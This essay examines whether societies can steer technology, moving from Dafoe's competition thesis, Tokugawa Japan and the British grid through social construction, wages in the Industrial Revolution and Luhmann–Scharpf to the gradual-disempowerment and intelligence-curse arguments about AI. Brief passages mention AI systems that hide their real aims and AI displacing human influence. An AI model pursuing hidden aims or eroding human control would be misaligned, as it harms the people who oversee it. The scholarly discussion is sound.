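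Japan kept its guns but stopped improving them. Galindo García recounts that flintlocks, which fire with a spark instead of a burning cord, had reached Japan by 1643. A Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. Flintlocks remained gifts and curiosities because villagers used their guns as farm tools and lords paraded theirs as signs of rank. The shoguns had no foreign war to fight, and they had good reason to keep better weapons away from lords who had once been their enemies.

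On 8 July 1853, four American ships under Commodore Matthew Perry entered Edo Bay. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Commodore Perry and the Opening of Japan*, the United States wanted access to the Japanese market and to ports where its ships could take on coal and supplies. Some of the ships ran on steam and could move against the wind, which Japanese ships could not. Japanese officials at first refused to speak to Perry, but *Commodore Perry sails into Tokyo Bay* (2010) records that, under threat of attack, they accepted a letter from the US president. Perry returned with nine ships in March 1854, and the shogunate signed a treaty on the 31st.

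Some Japanese writers had seen the danger long before. Galindo García mentions Aizawa Seishisai, who argued in 1825 that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons, and Sakuma Shōzan, who judged Edo's coastal defences poor in 1842. In 1845, a few years after Britain had defeated China in the First Opium War, Fujita Tōko proposed allowing foreign trade for a time so that Japan could modernize and escape China's fate. These men were doing what Dafoe calls vicarious selection, but their government did not follow them, because it was short of money and rearming the country meant rearming the lords. When it finally let the lords rearm, the domains of Satsuma and Chōshū led the revolt that overthrew it in 1868.

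The new government ruled in the name of the Meiji emperor and rebuilt the state around what it learned from the West. It abolished the domains in 1871 and introduced conscription in 1873. In 1876 it ended the warriors' hereditary stipends and allowed only soldiers, police and other authorized people to carry swords openly. It sent officials abroad to study industry, law and war, and opened the first railway in 1872. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

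The corrected history makes Japan a poor example of a people renouncing a useful weapon. The shoguns limited guns in order to stay in power, so even the restriction came from competition, though within the country. The rest of Dafoe's argument still holds. Japan let its military technology stand still for two centuries while it had no serious outside rival, then changed almost everything within a generation of meeting a stronger one. Its leaders still had choices about how to change, such as whether to restore the emperor. Siam, now Thailand, faced the same Western powers and kept its independence without becoming an industrial power, partly because Britain and France each preferred an independent Siam to one that the other controlled. Siam is only one case, so we can't tell from it how often states facing such competition can do the same.

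### The British grid

Dafoe's other example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, tests the thesis under milder conditions, since no military threat forced Britain to reorganize its electricity supply. Britain at first had many small local power systems, which Hughes thought suited a country that valued local control. When these became too expensive, Britain built a national grid.

The decisive war was the First World War, although Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that this happened at the time of the Second. Arms factories needed far more power than the scattered local systems could supply efficiently. London alone had dozens of suppliers, using many different voltages and frequencies. In 1926 Parliament created a Central Electricity Board to connect the most efficient stations, and most of the grid was built by 1933. The change therefore came in peacetime, after the war had exposed how inefficient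 the local systems were.

Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that when such a technology transforms warfare, it gives the greatest advantage to armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. A state cannot get that advantage by electrifying only its armed forces. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to transform armed forces in a similar way. If they are right, military rivalry affects how a country runs its factories and trains its engineers, as well as which weapons it buys.

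### How long a society can abstain

How much a society risks by refusing a technology depends largely on how fast its rivals grow by using it. Take two blocs with equal output. One abstains and grows at a rate *g* each year, and the other adopts the technology and grows at a faster rate *h*. After *t* years the abstaining bloc's share of their joint output is:

share = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 + *h*) ÷ (1 + *g*))^*t*)

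If the abstaining bloc grows at 2% a year and the adopter at 4%, the ratio in the inner brackets is 1.04 ÷ 1.02, or about 1.02. Over five years this compounds to 1.10, so the abstaining bloc still has about 48% of joint output. If the adopter grows at 30%, the ratio is about 1.27, which compounds to 3.36, and the abstaining bloc has 23%. No large economy has sustained growth of 30% a year, but some economists think it is possible if machines can do nearly all human work.

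| Adopter's yearly growth (abstainer grows at 2%) | Abstainer's share after 5 years | Abstainer's share after 20 years | Time until the adopter is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 48% | 40% | 36 years |
| 10% | 41% | 18% | 9 years |
| 30% | 23% | under 1% | 3 years |

At the smallest gap, a government could abstain for a political generation and still have an economy comparable in size to its rival's. At the largest, the rival's economy would be twice as large in less than one parliamentary term. Small gaps also matter if they last. An economy that grows half a percentage point faster than a rival that starts at the same size ends up almost three times as large after 215 years, roughly the length of Japan's isolation.

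These figures show only relative size. A country with nuclear weapons or a wide sea around it can be safe with a quarter of its rival's output, while a country on an open plain may be in danger with 45%. Countries that abstain can also catch up later, often quickly, as Meiji Japan did, because they can copy what others worked out slowly. Falling behind does lasting damage mainly when a rival uses its lead before the other country catches up, or when the lead itself makes catching up impossible.

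Restraint that costs a fixed share of output is also very different from restraint that lowers growth. If a country growing at 2% a year gives up 5% of its output, it falls about two and a half years behind where it would have been and stays that far behind. If restraint lowers its growth rate instead, it falls further behind every year.

### The same trap without armies

In his essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander extends the argument to any competition in which people can gain by sacrificing something they value. He calls this process Moloch, after an ancient god associated with child sacrifice.

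One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm, including itself, $1 a month. If all of them pollute, they all earn nothing. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one owner then switches the filter off, that farm saves $300, loses $1 to its own waste and earns $999, while the others earn $699 each. Every other owner has the same incentive, because switching off always gains a farm $299, however many others have already done it. Once 400 farms have switched off, even the polluters earn only $600, less than the $700 they earned when every farm ran a filter, and no farm can fix this alone.

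Alexander thinks life is better than this reasoning suggests because people often have resources to spare, physical limits prevent the worst sacrifices (an exhausted slave works badly), firms and governments must sometimes please customers and voters, and people can coordinate. He fears that technology will weaken most of these protections. As a remedy, he proposes a superintelligent AI that shares human values and is powerful enough to end the competition.

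The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a related argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a future in which minds can be software, copy themselves and compete for work. Minds that spend time on friendship, music or play might lose to minds that only work. If consciousness used resources without making minds more productive, competition might remove that too, leaving a highly productive economy with nobody in it to enjoy anything. Bostrom thinks only a *singleton*, his term for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, could reliably prevent this. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. A singleton could change which kinds of mind prosper, for example through taxes and subsidies.

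Dafoe tries to explain patterns in recorded history. Alexander and Bostrom go well beyond this by asking what would happen if competition continued until nobody had anything to spare. Alexander's fish farm example shows that sensible owners can ruin a lake they all depend on. It doesn't show how often this happens, because he chose numbers that make pollution profitable and left out any authority that could forbid it.

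### What weakens the pressure

Military selection works most directly when defeated states disappear, and that has become rare. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal studies the fate of states since 1816, counting a state as dead when it formally loses control of its foreign policy to another state. About half the countries on a map from 1816 no longer exist, but since 1945 hardly any state has died by conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a US-led coalition reversed the annexation within seven months. Fazal attributes much of the change to a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted and enforced.

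This is a serious objection to any claim that societies must keep up or perish, since a state can now fall far behind and survive. It applies less well to Japan, because Perry wanted a treaty rather than territory and got it by threatening force. Fazal also finds that since 1945 powerful states have more often replaced other countries' governments than taken their territory, so weak countries still have reason to worry. The norm against conquest also depends on one powerful state's willingness to enforce it, and may not last if that state becomes unwilling. Russia openly challenged the norm with its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

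Rich societies also have slack. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe for 80,000 Hours, pointed out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so fear of invasion hardly affects its housing policy. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot, but added that claims about losing ground to an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country. Slack lets a country bear a fixed economic cost, such as that of protecting old city centres or giving workers long holidays, but it offers much less protection when abstaining lowers growth. Some people can also abstain from a technology because others use it. The Amish in the United States do without cars and mostly without grid electricity, but the state that protects them uses both.

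Rules can change what competition rewards. On Alexander's lake, a fine of $300 a month for running without a filter would make pollution a losing strategy, and the farms could go on competing as hard as before. The norm against conquest similarly reduces what a state can win with a stronger army. So people can change the terms of competition, and they have done it before, even between armed rivals. But someone has to enforce the fine on the lake, and states have no common government to enforce rules between them. Whether they can keep to such rules without one depends partly on what each expects to gain or lose in an arms race.

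### Where effort lasts

Critics of determinism often say that calling a technology inevitable denies citizens the chance to imagine alternatives. Dafoe answers that reformers are worse off with a naive idea of what is possible. He told 80,000 Hours that history is not just the sum of everyone's efforts, because effort in one direction can provoke an equal effort against it. He wants people to put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

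Dafoe applies this to his own field. Researchers worried about the dangers of AI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. The method also made AI assistants much more useful. He suggests that without these researchers, companies might have solved the problem about two years later, because customers would not buy an assistant that ignored what they wanted. He still considers safety research a very good investment, but thinks it should concentrate on problems that the market will not solve in time, such as an AI system that hides its real aims.

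He also sees openings at the start of large infrastructure investments, before sunk costs make changing course expensive, and in crises, when much can depend on the ideas and character of the few people making decisions. He is more doubtful that anyone can pick the better of two technological paths in advance.

This advice is hard to follow because it is difficult to know beforehand where resistance will come. Dafoe's thesis gives a rough guide. Resistance should be strongest where a choice would quickly put a society behind a rival that could exploit its lead, and weak where the choice makes little difference to the society's strength. British governments in the 1920s were under pressure to connect the country's power stations. They were under much less pressure over who should sell the electricity, and local councils and private companies went on selling it until Parliament nationalized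 the industry in the late 1940s.

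## The view that ordinary institutions already steer

Legislatures, courts, firms, unions and professions routinely decide questions such as who may sell electricity and on what terms. Defenders of ordinary institutions think that, over decades, many such decisions determine most of a technology's effects on people, without anyone planning the overall result. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters struck for almost five months and won a contract under which studios could not require them to use AI. In 2025 a US appeals court ruled that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The contract and the ruling both changed what a studio could gain by automating a script, although neither the writers nor the judges had a plan for AI as a whole.

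### How the bicycle got its shape

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker set out an approach called the *social construction of technology* in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). They borrowed the sociology of science's rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist who follows it looks for social causes of belief in X-rays, which exist, as well as in N-rays, which do not. For technology, the rule means that "it worked better" cannot explain why a design won, because people first had to agree on what it was supposed to do.

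Their main example was the bicycle. The pedals on the standard model of the 1870s turned a huge front wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn. Athletic young men liked the speed and the danger. Women in long skirts could hardly mount it, and older men saw it as a machine that threw riders over the handlebars. Rosen writes in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* that the design took nineteen years to settle into low wheels, a chain driving the rear wheel, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Women, elderly men and racing cyclists were crucial to the result.

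John Dunlop offered the air tyre as a cure for vibration. The teaching notes *The Social Construction* recount that few people liked it at first, because it was ugly and hard to engineer, and that sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. They changed their minds when air tyres proved faster, an advantage Dunlop had not had in mind. Pinch and Bijker call the end of such a dispute *closure*. *The Social Construction of Technology* explains that design work stops when the groups that matter accept that a product works for them, whether or not it works in some objective sense.

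Yet although the cyclists chose speed as the standard, the air tyre was faster whatever anyone thought of it. Nor did any group choose the modern bicycle beforehand. The case is good evidence that people can influence the form a technology takes, but not that anyone steered the bicycle towards its modern form.

Langdon Winner and other critics complain that the approach ignores differences in power between social groups. Women could influence the design of bicycles because manufacturers wanted to sell to them. Cotton mill workers did not buy the machines they tended, so they needed another way to influence how owners used those machines.

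### When workers shared the gains

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson take up this problem in *Power and Progress* (2023). Many economists expect workers to gain from new technology because a more productive firm wants to hire more people and must raise wages to attract them. Acemoglu and Johnson call this the "productivity bandwagon" and think it works only under two conditions.

For wages to rise, the technology has to make an additional worker more valuable. Suppose ten people make 100 shirts a day, and a new machine lets two people make 120. Average output per worker has risen from 10 shirts to 60. But if the machine needs only two attendants, a third would add nothing, and the owner has no reason to pay more to attract one. Workers also need enough power to claim a share of the gains, through a union, a vote or a better job elsewhere. Acemoglu and Johnson call this *countervailing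 power*.

One case is Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. The average working year also grew by at least a fifth between 1760 and 1830. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the hardship of Britain's early industrial decades to both machinery and law. Textile machinery replaced skilled spinners and weavers, and mill owners staffed factories largely with women and children on low pay. In 1799 and 1800, Parliament banned workers from combining to raise wages, and in 1812 it made breaking knitting frames punishable by death. Workers could go to prison for leaving a job before their contract ended, and few working men could vote.

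Both conditions then improved. Railways needed drivers, guards, clerks and builders, and they increased demand for coal and iron. Parliament lifted the ban on unions in 1824 but restricted them again a year later. In 1833 it limited children's hours in textile mills and appointed inspectors to enforce the limit. It gave many urban working men the vote in 1867 and gave unions secure legal status in 1871.

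The timing does not fit the political half of this explanation well. Wages began to catch up in the 1840s, a generation before most of those workers could vote. In 1842 Parliament rejected a petition for the vote with more than three million signatures. Allen explains the same figures mainly by investment. He argues that early machinery made capital scarce and profitable, owners reinvested the profits, and wages rose once the stock of capital had caught up. Unions and votes may have sustained the rise in wages and spread it more widely, but they can hardly have started it. Companies also built railways to make money rather than to create better jobs.

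Britain's reforms are therefore better evidence that institutions can decide who benefits from a technology than that they can change its direction. Acemoglu wants institutions to do both. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) criticizes the dominant vision of AI, in which autonomous systems outperform people in more and more fields. The paper argues that this vision tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite, and it favors systems that add to human creativity and cooperation. Economists have a theory of how prices and policy could redirect invention in this way.

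US senator Bernie Sanders has focused on how the gains from AI are shared. *Technology and Society* reports that he describes AI as a force acting on society from outside, and that he proposes a 32-hour week with no loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy. The British case supports this approach more than it supports redirecting AI itself, because Parliament limited children's working hours and legalized unions without anyone redesigning the loom.

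### From invention to use

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies a similar view of institutions to AI. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep control of, and that it will change the economy over decades because people and organizations change slowly. They do not mean that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

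They separate three stages that forecasts of AI often combine. *Invention* produces new methods, such as a better language model. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Diffusion* spreads those products through the economy, as people and organizations learn to work with them. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new model, a legal research tool that uses it, and many law firms adopting the tool. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a model can improve quickly without legal practice changing quickly.

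Some of these limits are deliberate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow diffusion wherever errors could have serious consequences, partly because of regulation, and think governments can and must regulate new uses of this kind as they appear. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices to which automated trading probably contributed. It led to new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

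Other limits come from the work of reorganizing. Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* use the electrification of factories as an example. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines, so owners had to place machines where the shafts ran. Many at first replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, and gained little. Giving each machine its own motor brought greater gains. According to *AI's three stage revolution*, owners could then arrange the factory around the flow of materials, and without the big shafts it could be lighter and airier.

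Redesigning a factory around electric motors often meant putting up a new building, and few owners would abandon a sound one. The economic historian Paul David measured the delay, and *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes his results. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly forty years after the stations opened. Productivity growth in manufacturing then rose by about five percentage points in the 1920s, and David found that this increase was correlated with the installation of motors.

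Firms that adopted AI early seem to have had similar trouble. McElheran and colleagues (2025) studied industrial uses of AI between 2017 and 2021 and found early losses, which varied with a firm's age, strategy and practices. Large, established firms benefit from their scale but find it harder to adjust than newcomers do.

### How far AI has spread

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures that Fortune reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before, although models had improved greatly.

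Narayanan and Kapoor would predict this gap between capability and profit, but neither figure measures how much difference AI makes to the firms that use it. McKinsey's survey would count a firm the same way if its gain from AI grew from 1% of profit to 10%. The Census figure counts a company that tried a chatbot the same as one that reorganized around AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to look at how intensively people use AI. An August 2024 survey found that 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each assisted hour about a quarter more productive.

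Even by this measure, AI spread quickly at first. Less than two years after ChatGPT's release, AI's share of work hours was approaching the share of factory power that electric motors had reached after almost twenty years. The comparison is rough, and workers can start using a chatbot without a new building. Rebuilding factories was the slow part of electrification, and most firms have barely begun the equivalent for AI.

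### When AI does the research

The main challenge to this view is that AI might speed up its own development and then overcome the obstacles to its use. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Dan Williams describes the rival position that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, whereas electricity took decades. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that slow early effects do not show that AI will keep behaving like earlier technologies. A sufficiently capable AI system might do much of the work of redesigning a factory around itself, which an electric motor could not do.

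Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the first half of this challenge seriously. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want to measure progress towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates AI research. They see rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

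Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to change society only as fast as people and organizations adapt. Sceptics doubt that AI will soon cure most diseases, since clinical trials take years however fast AI finds drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but they also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. They want institutions to reform themselves and society to become more resilient, so that its safety does not depend on AI developers alone.

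Their argument is much stronger for hospitals than for AI laboratories. A laboratory can automate its own research without patients, with few outside approvals and with little need to persuade anyone, and AI already does a growing share of the work there. Slow diffusion through the rest of the economy would delay the use of the results in hospitals, courts and factories, unless the companies found ways to bypass those institutions, but it would not limit the pace of invention inside a few eager companies.

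### Luhmann and Scharpf

A debate in Darmstadt in September 1988, published the following year, addressed whether politics can direct the rest of society at all. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought that modern society consists of specialized systems, such as the economy, law, science and politics, each of which can process communication only in its own terms. As Mayntz and Scharpf (2005) explain in *Politische Steuerung – Heute?*, the economy responds to payment or non-payment, the law to legal or illegal, and politics to being in government or in opposition. On this view, a minister's policy reaches a firm only as a change in its costs, and the firm reacts for its own reasons. Luhmann called this "irritation" and compared economic policy to a rain dance.

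Luhmann accepted that policies have effects. In *Politische Steuerung*, he wrote that the answer to whether society is steerable must be no, but only because the question is badly put. Römhildt (2014), in *(Ent-)Politisierung als Erklärungsmuster*, sets out Luhmann's reasons. Billions of causes operate at once, so an intervention usually does more or less than intended. People also react to a policy as soon as a government announces it, so the situation it was meant for may no longer exist when it takes effect.

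In his reply to Luhmann, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf began with things that politicians had evidently done (reprinted in Hepp and Schmidt 2017, *Auf der Suche nach der Problemlösungsfähigkeit der Politik*). He pointed out that oil companies protested but sold unleaded petrol when environmental policy required it. Schools introduced the "new maths" after politicians intervened, and later dropped it. Scharpf chose simple cases on purpose, because Luhmann had never said clearly where influence ends and steering begins.

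Scharpf thought Luhmann had left out the people and organizations that work in several systems at once. Companies have legal departments, and large research organizations have a commercial director as well as a scientific one. A finance minister does not need to speculate in currencies to guess how speculators will react to a decision. Scharpf thought that no actor can steer alone, but that several actors who each hold part of the necessary power can do so if they take one another into account.

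Reducing lead in petrol is the better of the two examples, because a government can specify the product and test it. A government can change the mathematics syllabus, but it cannot order children to understand mathematics. Scharpf accepted that law and money are weak tools for changing people, and that steering fails more often than it succeeds.

Luhmann allowed that politics could reduce specific differences between how things are and how they should be, though few are suitable. Lead in petrol seems to be one of them. Römhildt concludes that Luhmann and Scharpf almost talked past each other, since Luhmann was thinking of whole systems and Scharpf of particular interventions. Scharpf was right that institutions can deliberately change the direction of a technology, but even many such successes would not show that anyone steers the techno-economic system as a whole.

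Scharpf also identified a limit on national steering that bears on AI. Competition can stop firms from doing what would benefit all of them, and until the 1970s a national government could often solve this problem by binding every domestic competitor to the same rules. Once markets for goods and capital became international, governments could no longer protect their firms from foreign rivals. By 2005 national economic policy had weakened so much that Mayntz and Scharpf asked whether Luhmann had been right after all.

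They decided that he had not, because governments had opened the markets themselves, most importantly by removing controls on moving capital abroad. Economic integration had not advanced steadily either. Trade and foreign investment peaked just before the First World War and regained that level only at the end of the 1980s. Governments had closed their economies during the depression of the 1930s, then reopened them slowly under rules that left room for domestic policy.

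This history is good evidence against the idea that market forces alone free markets from political control. But Mayntz and Scharpf accept that governments may have misjudged the later consequences of opening markets, and a government that chooses to give up a power without foreseeing the result is not steering.

### Steering or friction

Slow diffusion can likewise result from either friction or steering. An American factory owner who kept the steam shafts until the building wore out delayed electrification without meaning to, and this kind of friction slows good and bad uses alike. A drug regulator also causes delay, but it approves or rejects a drug based on the drug's effects on patients. An institution steers when its decision depends on what the technology does.

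Ordinary institutions can slow good uses of AI more than harmful ones. A hospital that wants to use AI has to satisfy regulators, insurers and its own staff, while a criminal who wants to use it for fraud needs nobody's permission. Professions can also protect themselves in the name of protecting the public. Kapoor and colleagues give bans on legal advice by AI as an example of defending the status quo for its own sake, though they agree that slowing change can provide valuable time.

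How useful that time is depends on how fast institutions correct their mistakes. A legislature that needs ten years to notice a harm, pass a law and see the results can try four times while a technology spreads over forty years, as electric motors did. If the technology spreads in eight years, even the first attempt comes too late. British workers waited roughly two generations for wages to catch up with output, and many handloom weavers died before that happened. Later workers could use the time they had because mill owners and railway companies still needed people to run their machines.

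## The view that human influence depends on human work

An employer who needs workers has to keep them willing to work, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers has a similar reason to look after them. AI could remove both needs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people would then slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. They make six claims:

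1. People live within large systems, such as economies and governments, which serve human preferences fairly well. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep these systems working for them in two ways. They act on them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems also depend on human labour and thought.
3. If AI takes over the labour and the thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
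4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one makes drift in the others worse.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people will no longer be able to command resources or influence outcomes. They may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

The deliberate actions in the second claim are called *explicit control*. *Implicit alignment* is the tendency of institutions to serve people because they need people's work and cooperation. For example, a general who wants to fire on a crowd has to find soldiers who will shoot. Nobody designed this safeguard, and it exists only because armies need soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit alignment because every society so far has had it, which also makes its importance hard to test.

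Explicit control often depends on the same need for human work. A strike works only if the employer cannot do without the strikers. A purchase takes money, which most people get from work. Voting seems less dependent on work, because a ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job.

### The economy, the state and culture

Workers earn about 60% of US output, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Firms therefore mostly make what people want to buy, and people can afford it largely because firms pay them. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for the new tasks too. A firm that keeps people involved in its decisions may lose to one that does not, which is the competitive pressure Dafoe describes, here between firms.

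Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people's spending directs 70 of them. The economy then grows tenfold while people's spending only doubles. People can buy twice as much, but they direct 14% of output instead of 70%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In *absolute disempowerment*, people can no longer secure what they need, perhaps because AI-run firms outbid them for land and energy. Many people would experience relative disempowerment as growing prosperity. It leads to absolute disempowerment only if the prices of necessities rise faster than incomes and governments do nothing about it.

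Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and enforce the law, and any of these people can leak information or refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for administration and policing would face fewer refusals. Elections could continue, but legislators might rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones.

In culture, people have always created ideas and passed them on, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems can produce and spread ideas without suffering the consequences, which would weaken this check on harmful beliefs.

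Losses in one area can then spread to the others. A company that earns more by automating can spend more on lobbying against limits on automation. People who spend much of their time with AI companions may come to support property rights for AI systems, which would further reduce the human share of the economy. A government could tax AI companies to support people who lost their jobs, but it would then depend on those companies for its revenue.

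### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI with oil. A government that lives on taxes from a varied economy gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a financial reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A *rentier state*, which lives mainly on income from a natural resource such as oil, has much less reason to, because better schools do not increase oil production. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that earn their money from AI to lose interest in people for the same reason.

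A common objection is that people will always want humans in some jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer needs skilled workers has little financial reason to pay for schools. They expect the curse to be stronger than the oil curse, because oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and because oil wells still need workers.

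Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies nearly as much as some rely on oil. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's public revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. By comparison, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in 2022 among members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Drago and Laine later founded Workshop Labs, a company that aimed to keep people economically useful by helping them pass on their skills to AI systems they control. This approach assumes they are right that human influence depends on human work, since it tries to preserve people's economic value rather than protect people who have none.

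### What oil does to governments

Political scientists have written hundreds of papers on how resource wealth affects government since 2001, when Michael Ross published an influential article on oil and democracy. Ross finds strong evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer, increases some kinds of corruption and helps start violent conflicts in poor and middle-income countries. The evidence is much weaker for other minerals.

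Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the link between resource wealth and authoritarianism. Most earlier studies had compared oil-rich countries with other countries over fairly short periods. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) explains that such countries may differ in lasting ways that affect both their politics and their reliance on oil. For example, a badly governed country may depend on oil because nobody wants to build anything else there. Haber and Menaldo therefore compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no general tendency for resource wealth to undermine democracy.

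Andersen and Ross replied that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s, but that oil has clearly hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Foreign companies took most of the profits until governments in developing countries gained control of them in the 1970s. This plausibly explains the change, and it limits the analogy with AI, because a government gets the income of a rentier state only if it can tax or own the source. Countries without large AI companies might lose the taxes their workers pay and get little in return, which would leave them poor without freeing their rulers from needing the public.

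Norway is the usual counterexample. It has been a stable democracy since independence in 1905, long before it found oil, and had a capable civil service with little corruption. It saved much of its oil money in a public fund, worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote. They accept that good institutions can overcome the curse, but doubt that many countries could copy Norway in time. Norway is also a weak test, because about 70% of its public revenue comes from sources other than oil, and its government still needs people to work.

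Drago and Laine contrast Norway with the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has vast mineral wealth and extreme poverty. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much. Drago and Laine also use a better pair, Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries were very poor around 1970, each then had a single autocrat for decades, and both earned slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109.

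Neither ruler depended on taxing workers, so a difference in economic need cannot easily explain this gap. Eibl and Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power in the middle of a rebellion. Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people in an AI economy. A ruler can withdraw concessions once the danger has passed, and AI surveillance and cheap drones could make revolts much easier to defeat.

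### Whether influence follows economic need

People gain influence from their work when they can withhold it, not simply because they are needed. Plantation owners in the American South depended completely on enslaved workers, who had no vote and could not leave. Because the owners needed them, the workers got food and shelter but little more, which is all that Haff's rule of provision would predict. British mill workers were also indispensable during the decades when their wages lagged behind output.

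Some people have influence without working. Governments in rich democracies are reluctant to cut pensions, because pensioners vote. Shareholders can replace the managers of companies they don't work for. But both groups rely on institutions that other people's work sustains. Officials count the votes, judges enforce the shareholders' rights, and a government that ignored either group could face resistance from employees and soldiers. These cases therefore don't show that a whole population can have influence without working.

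The history of voting rights suggests that elites shared power out of fear of revolution as well as need for people's work. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026) sets out a standard model in which a ruling elite gives the public just enough to make revolution not worth the risk. The threat of revolution passes, so the public has little reason to trust promises made while it lasts. The elite can make a promise credible by putting it into an institution that is hard to reverse, such as the right to vote. Across Europe between 1820 and 1938, governments tended to extend the vote when the threat of revolution was greater. In the 1880s Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, introduced social insurance in the hope of winning over supporters of the socialist party he had banned.

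This evidence is partly reassuring for people whose work loses its value, because crowds can frighten a government even if their members have no jobs, and the institutions were meant to outlast that fear. But those institutions have lasted in populations that could still strike and whose sons served in the army. Nobody knows how long they would last without that leverage.

### A model of revolt and repression

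Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, model what happens when automation makes revolt more attractive. Workers who stay out of a revolt keep their wages. Those who join gain a reward if it succeeds, and the reward grows with the income of capital, but they lose their wages if it fails. Each worker has only a rough idea of how strong the regime is and has to guess what the others will do. If the state neither shares income nor represses anyone, then:

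chance that the regime survives = (labour's share of income ÷ capital's share) ÷ β

Here β measures how tempting revolt is. If β is 2 and labour receives 60% of income, the regime has a 75% chance of surviving. If automation cuts labour's share to 40%, the chance falls to 33%.

Individual firms ignore this danger when they automate, so they automate more than capital owners as a group would like and create too few new tasks for people. A state that acts for the owners can limit automation, share income with workers or repress them. Sharing becomes more expensive as automation advances, whereas repression in the model costs a fixed share of output. Once the economy has enough capital, the state therefore chooses repression, unless repression is very expensive or the threat of revolt is very weak.

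The model gives a similar result for a democracy in which workers set the taxes. If repression costs 20% of output and has a 5% chance of failing, the owners in a highly automated economy would keep an average of 76% of output (0.95 × 0.80) by overthrowing the democracy. They would prefer a coup if taxes took more than 24% of output, a rate that many democracies already exceed.

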